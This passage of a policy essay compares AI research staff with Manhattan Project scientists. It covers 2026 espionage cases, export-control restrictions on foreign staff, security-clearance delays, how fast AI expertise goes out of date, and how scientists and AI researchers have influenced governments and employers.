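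The companies leave so much open partly because academic researchers are used to discussing their work freely, and many would not join a company that ran like Oak Ridge. Engineers also find mistakes faster when they can read everybody's code. Oppenheimer allowed open discussion at Los Alamos for the same reasons, but the site was fenced and guarded, and security officers had investigated the people who worked there.

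An AI company can't investigate its staff in that way. Most of the leading companies have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to check someone's background must describe the inquiry in writing, get the person's written consent and offer a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He argued that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence altogether, because a company can't sensibly show a possible spy what it knows about him. The rules help everyone else by letting applicants correct false reports, which Joseph Rotblat managed at Los Alamos only because security officers confronted him with his file.

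### The cases of Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While Google still employed him, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's office so that Ding would appear to be at work while he was in China.

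The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that a judge had thrown them out. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, well above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network.

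The January verdict is no longer proof that Ding stole for China, though some news reports still describe it that way. The law also punishes the disclosure of company secrets and state secrets differently. Britain gave Fuchs 14 years, the most its law allowed for passing secrets to a country that had been an ally. An American who knowingly gave Restricted Data to a foreign country could have faced 20 years or worse.

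On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind the television in an executive conference room, plugged into a USB port and wrapped in toilet paper. On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with illegally using or trying to use a device to record conversations, which carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. They allege that he had no authority to enter the room, that a camera later filmed him looking behind the television, and that security staff found a similar recorder in his bag. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

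The complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). *The Indian Express* reports that a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with Alfozan and wanted to hire him for a planned AI business in Saudi Arabia. But authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved, National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly taken code or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

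### How many researchers are foreign?

After Alfozan's arrest, Amy Kremer, who chairs a campaign group called Humans First, warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, *Mint* reports. Restricting them would affect a large part of the field. *Just Security* gives two estimates, which measure different things. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that as of July 2023 roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This broad definition includes American citizens who arrived as babies and, presumably, those who were born in the United States and took a degree abroad.

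The other estimate, from the think tank MacroPolo, is that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. *Just Security* adds that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That figure presumably describes only an elite group, since Chinese companies and universities employ so many of these researchers. No leading AI company publishes the share of its staff who are foreign citizens, which is the number that matters most for export law.

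The Manhattan Project depended on foreigners too. Fermi was legally an enemy alien until October 1942, when the government stopped classifying Italians that way, and he ran the first nuclear reactor that December. Officials distrusted many of the émigrés, Szilard especially, but judged them individually. Nationality turned out to be a poor guide to who would spy, since the scientists who passed secrets to the Soviet Union included Fuchs, a naturalised British subject, and Hall, an American.

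### The June letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners as a group. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any country or foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

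Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also stopped its own foreign employees from using them. After two weeks of negotiation, Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access. The settlement applied only to those two models, and *Just Security* warns that Commerce could impose the same controls on any company's next model. *The Information* had reported that officials earlier considered barring foreign employees throughout the industry from using the most advanced models, but left this out of the president's executive order on testing because companies objected.

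The legal basis was the deemed export rule, which defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked with for decades. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. A chip designer who shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague in Texas counts as exporting it to India. The rule normally applies to particular technologies, so a foreign employee can do the rest of her job. Commerce controlled the whole model, which put most of a foreign AI researcher's work off limits.

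The episode was mild compared with losing a Q clearance, since it lasted 18 days and nobody accused the employees of anything. But the lack of an accusation was also the problem. Oppenheimer got a list of charges and a hearing, however unfair, whereas nobody asked an Anthropic researcher from Canada to show that she was trustworthy, so she had no way to do it.

### Vetting by degrees

A week before the letter, Trump had signed a memorandum that took a different approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. It suggests several kinds of help, including "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and testing the companies' defences. It doesn't require companies to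 vet anyone or officials to help.

*Just Security* proposes using this help to match the vetting to the damage an employee could do. Most foreign staff would need only a check of their immigration status and the government's lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, would face questions about regular travel, business ties and contacts with foreign officials. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would need something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks. Companies would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the responses, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't stored in any file.

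Some cases would still need an export licence. The company must apply separately for each person, attach a résumé and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. Existing exceptions cover citizens of some partner countries but not Chinese citizens, and the government's policy is to refuse military technology licences for Chinese nationals. *Just Security* would therefore exclude some employees from weapons-related tests but not from advanced models in general.

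This is much better than a blanket ban, but it would probably have missed the year's two best-known suspects. Ding became a lawful permanent resident in 2021, and Alfozan is also one. Export law does not normally count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a company could lawfully show them controlled technology without a licence. Google might have discovered Ding's start-ups if it had asked everyone with similar access about outside business and foreign contacts. A company that wants to stop thieves should vet people, including citizens, according to what they can access.

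The paper also suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and only recommend whether an employee should have access. The advantage is that this would get around California's disclosure rules, but it would also bring back the worst feature of the Oppenheimer hearing, where the board read FBI files that his lawyer could not see. An engineer might lose her job because of a secret file and, unlike a government employee, might have no board to appeal to. If officials advise companies this way, someone independent should be able to read the file on the employee's behalf.

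China is the obvious place for researchers to go if American companies turn them away. *Just Security* describes recruitment programmes such as Qiming, which have also approached leading researchers with no ties to the country. The Chinese government seems at least as concerned with keeping researchers as with recruiting them. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and *The Information* reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. These reports describe informal instructions rather than a published law, and they do not show how many researchers the restrictions affect now.

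### Why AI experts rarely move into government

The government could also bring AI researchers into government and give them security clearances, as it did with physicists. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that the ordinary ways of doing this are far too slow for an emergency, such as the theft of a powerful model.

Only US citizens can get a security clearance, which rules out many people at the start, although agencies can sometimes give foreigners limited access. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often more than a year, a long time in a field that changes as fast as AI. Investigators still interview relatives, neighbours and former colleagues, much as the FBI did for the AEC. Past drug use is a particular problem for people from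 Silicon Valley, and agencies disagree about how much of it to forgive. Some agencies grant interim clearances, which can save months, but others restrict the holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

Owning shares in an AI company can also make it harder for a researcher to work in government. Federal conflict-of-interest rules may require an official to sell her stake or stay out of decisions that affect it, and few people would give up a fortune to work in Washington for six weeks. Anthropic's staff can sell their shares only in stages, so some could not sell their whole stake even if they wanted to. Rules for former officials can also limit a researcher's work after she leaves government.

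Federal agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities, state governments and some non-profits lend employees and share the cost. For-profit companies can't take part, so an agency can borrow a professor from Stanford but not an engineer from OpenAI. It can appoint the engineer as an expert or consultant, but then she can't do work that regular employees already do. Even the faster ways of hiring routinely take three to six months.

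The AEC avoided much of this, because its contractors employed the weapons scientists and most of its advisers kept their university posts. The institute suggests a similar remedy, in which agencies could sign contracts with suitable organisations before a crisis and call on their staff within weeks. Contractors' employees generally aren't subject to the personal conflict-of-interest rules, though they can't make decisions on the government's behalf. The institute's most ambitious proposal is a reserve of experts who already have clearances and keep their ordinary jobs until the government needs them.

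Trump's June memorandum also called for a reserve of AI experts from outside government and gave officials until early October to begin setting it up. A reserve would address the clearance delay, because members could get their clearances before an emergency. It would not help researchers who are not U.S. citizens, and a reservist from Anthropic would still own shares in the company.

### Do companies now hold the secrets?

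In 1950 officials controlled the important nuclear secrets and scientists had to ask for them. For the AI models themselves, that position has largely reversed. Companies' internal models are typically more capable and less restricted than the versions they sell, according to *Just Security*. Officials see a new model before release only if the company agrees to show it, and the Institute for Law & AI found that most of the people who could understand it work outside government.

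Part of the government's ignorance comes from slow purchasing rather than secrecy. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to close the gap between the AI that the public can use and the AI available to national security staff. Some officials, then, lacked tools that any customer could buy.

The government also has secrets that companies need. Anthropic can't judge on its own whether Claude's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because the correct answers are Restricted Data and few of its staff could lawfully see them. It has had to ask the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that now runs the weapons programme, to help test its models. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that company security teams do not. The threshold for the government's tests of new models is also classified.

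The companies' secrets are also harder to keep. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may leave every document behind, but she will still remember which experiments failed, and that may be the most useful thing she knows if her new employer is trying to catch up.

Companies now hold some of the secrets and the government holds others, and few people have access to both. Fermi's clearance gave him the technical facts about the hydrogen bomb and a part in the official argument over whether to build it. An AI researcher gets the technical facts from her employer, but she needs the government's permission to hear the classified part of the policy argument. A Chinese citizen at Anthropic may understand Claude better than anyone in the Pentagon, but she can't get the clearance needed to advise the Pentagon on how to use it.

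## Does expert advice go out of date faster?

An American researcher at Anthropic can get a security clearance, unlike her Chinese colleague, but the models she knew best may be obsolete by the time it arrives. Physicists who designed bombs in the 1940s and 1950s went on advising the government for decades. Whether she could do the same depends on how fast the technology changes, how fast an expert's knowledge loses its value, and how fast institutions decide. People tend to confuse these three speeds. The leading AI model is now typically overtaken within weeks. A researcher's knowledge of one company's models probably stays current for a year at most, but some of her other knowledge, including much of what officials need, should last much longer.

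### Two long careers

The United States tested its first fission bomb in July 1945 and its first hydrogen device more than seven years later, on 1 November 1952. Almost 11 years after that, in August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

Hans Bethe advised the government during all of those 18 years. He led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In 1958 he chaired an official panel on whether the United States could detect secret Soviet tests, and that summer he went to Geneva, where experts from both sides discussed how to police a test ban. The treaty took five more years, but his knowledge of how bombs explode remained just as useful throughout the talks.

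Richard Garwin's knowledge stayed useful even longer. In 1951, at age 23, he turned an idea from Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam into the design for the 1952 test. He chaired the State Department's advisory board on arms control from 1993 to 2001, and in 1998 he sat on a commission that assessed foreign missile threats for Congress.

These are two of the most successful careers in the field, and the government probably stopped consulting many other designers much sooner. But there is good reason to think a bomb designer's knowledge should last. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had worked out the essential principles before the project began in 1942, so most of what remained was engineering. According to Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), physicists could estimate with pen and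 paper how much uranium a bomb needed, and roughly predict how plutonium would behave before anyone had made any. The same post contrasts this with AI, where researchers can predict near-term scores on particular tests fairly well but struggle to say what a model with those scores will do in the world.

Judgements about particular weapons went out of date faster than the physics behind them. When the General Advisory Committee opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, part of its case was that nobody knew how to make one that worked well. Teller and Ulam found a way early in 1951, and Oppenheimer soon dropped his technical objections. The technical part of the committee's advice had lasted less than two years, though its moral objections did not depend on the design.

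### How fast AI models change

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

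GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks that take a person about four minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, could do tasks that take about three hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, estimated that the length of these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The usual figure is now about four months. METR's update of 20 November 2026 used much longer tasks than before (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to a second-hand account, the latest models can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

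All these numbers are rough. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the true figure could plausibly have been from five to 66 hours. The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had trouble determining what it couldn't do. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours on the older tasks are unreliable.

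The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the measure is almost useless for predicting whether AI will soon replace office workers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and finds that models handle much shorter tasks there and that task length grows more slowly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of that length without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their horizon on OpenAI's own work in October was therefore probably a few hours, nowhere near a week. Naam is probably right that models handle much shorter tasks in internal use, but doubling the success rate in seven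 months is still very fast progress.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Because the count is of models, it presumably includes times when a company overtook itself. The gains at each change have also become smaller, and older models can remain useful after a new one takes the lead. In *AI #197*, from December 2026, Zvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but says he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5.

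### How long insider knowledge lasts

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a departing AI researcher's knowledge loses its value, so companies have to guess. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months after they leave, and pays their normal salaries during that time, according to Fortune (2025). A company that pays a researcher not to work for a year presumably thinks her knowledge will stay useful for most of that year. DeepMind also holds back some strategically sensitive papers for six months, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

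A year may be too low an estimate, because DeepMind is based in London and English courts enforce such clauses only if they are reasonably short. It may also be too high, because a year away from the work, even on full pay, discourages people from leaving.

The time rivals take to catch up gives another estimate of how fast expertise goes out of date. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's index. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by at most 14. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and Windows on Theory reports Richard Rhodes's estimate that spying saved the Soviets about two years. An AI company's technical lead therefore seems to last months, while the American nuclear lead lasted years. But a rival can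 match a model's scores without learning how its makers achieved them, so some of a company's methods can stay secret after it loses its lead.

The clearest evidence that outsiders fall behind comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR's staff had access to internal data and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They all study AI progress for a living, and they seem to have been wrong partly because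 the models they could see were older than the ones Anthropic was using.

Even with access, METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during those 11 weeks. Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, saying it could help other developers, so outside readers are already behind again.

An expert's general skill stays useful longer than the secrets she knows. In June 2026 Anthropic hired John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The version that made him famous dates from 2020, and Anthropic can't have hired him for the secrets of a six-year-old model. Knowledge of people may go out of date faster. A researcher who left DeepMind in July would have been wrong within weeks about who ran it, because in August Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control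 to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

### A clearance that takes 206 days

In early 2025, the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days, against a government goal of 114. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites these figures from the Government Accountability Office.

If each model leads for seven weeks, the lead would change about four times in 206 days. If task length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it would grow by a factor of 2^(206/122), or slightly more than threefold, over the same period.

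| | Over 206 days | Over the 114-day goal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of leading model, at seven weeks each | About 4 | About 2 |
| Growth in task length, doubling every seven months | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Growth in task length, doubling every four months | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | 3.7 times | 2.1 times |

Suppose a researcher had applied for a clearance on 5 February 2026, the day Claude Opus 4.6 came out. After 206 days, she would have received it on 30 August, a few days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. During her wait, the best estimate of the longest tasks a model could complete in half of its attempts would have risen from 12 hours to about a working week, roughly the threefold growth in the table. This agreement with the table may be luck, since METR changed its tasks in between and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very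 uncertain.

The delay affects her knowledge less than the example suggests. If she keeps her job while she waits, she learns about each new model as it arrives, so her advice is still current when it finally reaches the government. Her knowledge starts to go out of date when she leaves the company for a government post and can no longer see its unreleased models. If DeepMind's non-compete periods are a fair guide, she would know little of current commercial value by the end of a two-year appointment. Officials may still find her very useful, because most of them have never trained or tested a model and they need somebody who understands how companies do it.

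This is an argument for advisers who keep their ordinary jobs, as most members of the General Advisory Committee did. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar case for its proposed reserve of experts. It expects the most current knowledge to stay with people working on the newest models, and also thinks hundreds of permanent specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much.

### Fifty-six days in 1945

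The nuclear programme sometimes moved too fast for its advisers. On 11 June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists finished the Franck Report, which warned against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan, and 56 days later the United States bombed Hiroshima. AI models that top Epoch's index now hold the lead for a median of about the same length of time.

Technical knowledge also aged quickly during the war. In July 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon its main plutonium design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another, because plutonium from reactors would have set off the reaction too early. The laboratory reorganised around a different method, which squeezed the plutonium with explosives, and tested it a year later. By then, much of what a physicist who had left in the spring of 1944 knew about the plutonium bomb's design would have been out of date.

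The contrast with AI is strongest for the 1950s, when the government had a standing group of advisers with clearances and some, though not all, of its decisions took years. Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb three months after the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee met in 1949, but the test ban took nearly five years of negotiation. Hans Bethe could influence the slower decision about testing partly because he already had his clearance when the work began.

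American officials may now have to make decisions about AI as fast as their predecessors made decisions in 1945. Under Trump's June order, they have up to 30 days to test a new model before its release. An expert who applied for a security clearance on the first day would typically get it about six months after the tests ended. Officials can grant access faster when they want to. In January 2025 Trump authorised interim access to top-secret information, for up to six months, for people starting work in his administration.

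Scientific bodies have had the same difficulty. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. By October its leaders had decided that a yearly report was too slow and had published an update. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 subjects, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year.

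### Which expertise lasts

Martin and Halina's 2019 essay is a good example of how unevenly advice about AI ages. They wrote that no AI project came near the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $30 billion in today's money. Zvi estimates that Anthropic alone has since committed roughly $800 billion to computing. But the essay's point that AI lacks the settled theory nuclear physicists had in 1942 still looks right.

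In evaluation too, specific tests have gone out of date faster than the skill of designing them. METR's original tasks date from March 2025, and 14 months later METR was warning that they could not reliably measure the best models. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff were judging competitors for their own jobs, so a second opinion would help. But OpenAI has had a similar experience. Its agents still struggle to plan experiments and often produce work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. A researcher who can tell whether a test measures what it is meant to should therefore be useful to the government for years, even if each test she writes is useful for only one year.

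Security advice can last too. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote his memo on OpenAI's poor security in 2023, and in July 2026 outside researchers still reached the company's main store of code. OpenAI had replaced its leading model many times in between. The advice to limit who can see what dates back at least to General Groves. Knowledge of how intruders get in goes out of date faster, because they can now use AI to break in.

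Advice about institutions lasts longest when it doesn't depend on the state of the technology. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress since May 2025. At the usual rate, the leading AI model would have changed about 11 times since then, but the bill is no less relevant, because an employee who reports a danger needs protection from her boss whichever model is ahead.

California's SB 53 is more likely to go out of date. It applies to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, a number that experts chose as a rough sign of danger. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, so the most capable model of August 2025 may have fallen below the threshold. By April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model with practically the same score on Epoch's index, which Epoch thinks took about a seventh as much computing to train as GPT-5.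 California's lawmakers seem to have expected this, because the law requires state officials to review its definitions every year from 2027.

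## Which lessons about influence carry over?

In the summer of 1945, some of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb objected to dropping it on Japanese cities without warning. The government did so anyway. Within a year, many of the same physicists, most of whom held no office, had helped to defeat a bill written by War Department lawyers. Scientists did best when somebody with power wanted the same thing and needed their help to get it, so the usual lesson from the nuclear case, that officials ignore scientists who have no power, is only partly true. AI researchers have an advantage because their employers need them. This has won them some concessions from companies, but so far very little from the government.

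### The Chicago scientists in 1945

The University of Chicago's wartime laboratory designed the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. It had finished most of that work by early 1945, so its scientists had time to think about what would follow. Some had started earlier. Inkstick mentions the Jeffries Report of 1944, in which Enrico Fermi and other physicists outlined the implications of nuclear energy.

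In June 1945 James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, led a committee of seven that included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. They argued that using the atomic bomb in a surprise attack on Japan would cost the United States the trust of other countries and start an arms race. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many nations. Franck took their report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but did not get to see him and left it with an assistant.

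Stimson's advisers had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb without warning. Four physicists who advised them, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, then considered a demonstration, but reported on 16 June that they could think of none likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. The Chicago group therefore had to persuade Stimson and Truman against the advice of the scientists Stimson listened to.

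Szilard tried other routes. In late May he had visited James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless he had publicly told Japan what terms it would have to accept and Japan had refused to surrender. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Groves held on to it. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the order to bomb had gone out, and Truman almost certainly never read it.

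None of this changed what happened at Hiroshima. The scientists could not have stopped the bombing by refusing to work either, because by July the Army had nearly all the material it needed for the first bombs. The report did help shape the campaign that followed, because several of its contributors led that campaign.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill on atomic energy. It would have put the technology under a part-time commission that could include military officers, and set long prison terms for breaking its secrecy rules. May's committee held one day of hearings and planned no more.

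Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos protested, and May reluctantly allowed a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified against the bill. The scientists were again divided, as Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had urged Congress to pass it quickly. But dozens of younger scientists went to Washington, where politicians who had first heard of nuclear fission in August were eager for an explanation.

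The scientists found allies who disliked the bill for their own reasons. Truman's budget director thought it gave the president too little control over the commission. Senators did not want May's committee to settle the matter. The Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, with the physicist Edward Condon as his scientific adviser. In December McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission, and Truman soon backed civilian control. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, senators tried to give the military a veto over the commission. The scientists and their supporters organised a mass letter-writing campaign, and the senators settled for a military committee that could advise and object. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

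The scientists' clearest achievement was delaying the bill. Without their protests, May might well have got it through the House before most members understood it, and the delay gave the budget director and the senators time to act. The scientists deserve a good share of the credit for civilian control. But they did not get the openness that many of them wanted, because the Act that created a civilian commission also created Restricted Data and allowed the death penalty for disclosing it.

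### The advisory committee in 1949

Unlike Szilard in 1945, the scientists on the General Advisory Committee were officially asked for their opinion. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked them whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against it. They recommended more and better fission weapons instead.

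Three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Lewis Strauss, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Edward Teller and McMahon opposed them. McMahon now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and wanted the hydrogen bomb badly. Truman asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the Commission's chairman to advise him. At a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, he asked them whether the Soviets could build the bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

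The committee's advice may have delayed the decision by a few weeks. The government did build many more fission weapons, but Truman had approved an expansion of production before the committee met, so the committee can't take credit for the increase.

The scientists won in 1946 with McMahon's help and lost in 1950 when he opposed them, which suggests that they never had much power over him. He agreed with them about who should run the programme but not about what it should build.

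### Do scientists need power of their own?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis wrote a report on how Szilard, Niels Bohr and others tried to steer nuclear policy. They conclude that only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them, and that prestige, expertise, access and good arguments are not enough.

Bohr is their best example. In 1944 he wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to prevent an arms race. He was one of the most famous scientists alive, and he met both Churchill and Roosevelt. Churchill was hostile. Roosevelt told Bohr that he agreed with him, but a month later he met Churchill and signed a secret agreement to keep the project from everybody else and put Bohr under surveillance. The 1949 vote also fits their thesis, since the committee had access and expertise and Truman overruled it.

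The campaign of 1945 and 1946 is harder for Burja and Lerangis to explain. Most of the young scientists who went to Washington had no position in government and had never met a president, yet they helped to change a law. Burja and Lerangis could fairly reply that their claim was only about what happens "reliably", and that decision-makers such as McMahon happened to want what the scientists wanted. But the scientists still did something McMahon could not have done alone, because he needed people who could explain the subject and had the public's trust.

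The circumstances also differed. In June 1945 a handful of men made the decision in secret, and Groves controlled access to them. But the atomic energy bill had to pass both houses of Congress in public, and most members did not understand the subject. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that politicians in those years took seriously ideas they would normally have called naive because the bomb had been so spectacular and the sense of crisis so strong. By 1949 the decision was secret again, and the Soviet test had made restraint look dangerous.

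Looking only for immediate results can also miss slower ones. The political scientist Emanuel Adler credits Szilard with anticipating much of the later thinking about arms control. Szilard was, for instance, among the first to oppose defences against ballistic missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972, eight years after his death. He influenced members of the government's inner circle without ever belonging to it.

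The thesis therefore needs qualifying. Scientists without power of their own can change a decision if many people share in making it, the scientists can argue in public, and some of the decision-makers need them. They have almost no chance if one man decides in secret.

### Expertise and bargaining power

AI researchers can also put pressure on their employers. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) explains the researchers' early successes with two theories, one about experts and one about workers.

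Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share an understanding of how something works, a standard for judging evidence and a political aim. Such a group tends to persuade officials when the issue is new and uncertain and when its members have access and good data, get involved early and are more united than their opponents. These conditions fit the campaign of 1945 and 1946 fairly well, except that the scientists were divided. In 1949 the committee's opponents were organised, could use the Soviet test as a simple argument and had eminent physicists of their own.

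Belfield's other theory comes from the study of trade unions. Workers have bargaining power if they can harm an employer that refuses their demands and can withstand the harm to themselves. AI researchers could do both in 2020. They were so scarce that companies paid newcomers $300,000 or more a year, and estimates of the world's supply ranged from about 22,000 people to 300,000. The companies' products needed constant upkeep, so a company could not build up stocks to sell during a strike. A researcher who resigned could soon find another job. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, who said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" because there weren't enough of them to go around. The main weaknesses Belfield saw were that hardly any researchers belonged to a union and that many had signed nondisclosure agreements.

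Atomic scientists also had some bargaining power. After the war, the government worried that they would all return to their universities, and many did. But a physicist who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb had no rival employer to join, so the programme's managers could wait or recruit others.

Belfield thought AI researchers' continued influence would depend on whether companies' demand for them still exceeded the supply and whether they stayed united as their numbers grew.

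### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April, and a few resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons.

The protest almost certainly changed Google's decision about the contract. Google had sought the work, and what had changed by June was mainly the reaction of its staff and the press. Bargaining power explains the result better than expertise does, because the employees weren't telling their managers anything new about drones. The concession was also cheap. The contract was reportedly worth $9 million at first, and losing a few dozen good engineers could have cost Google more than that, though leaked emails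 suggested that executives hoped the contract would bring in much more.

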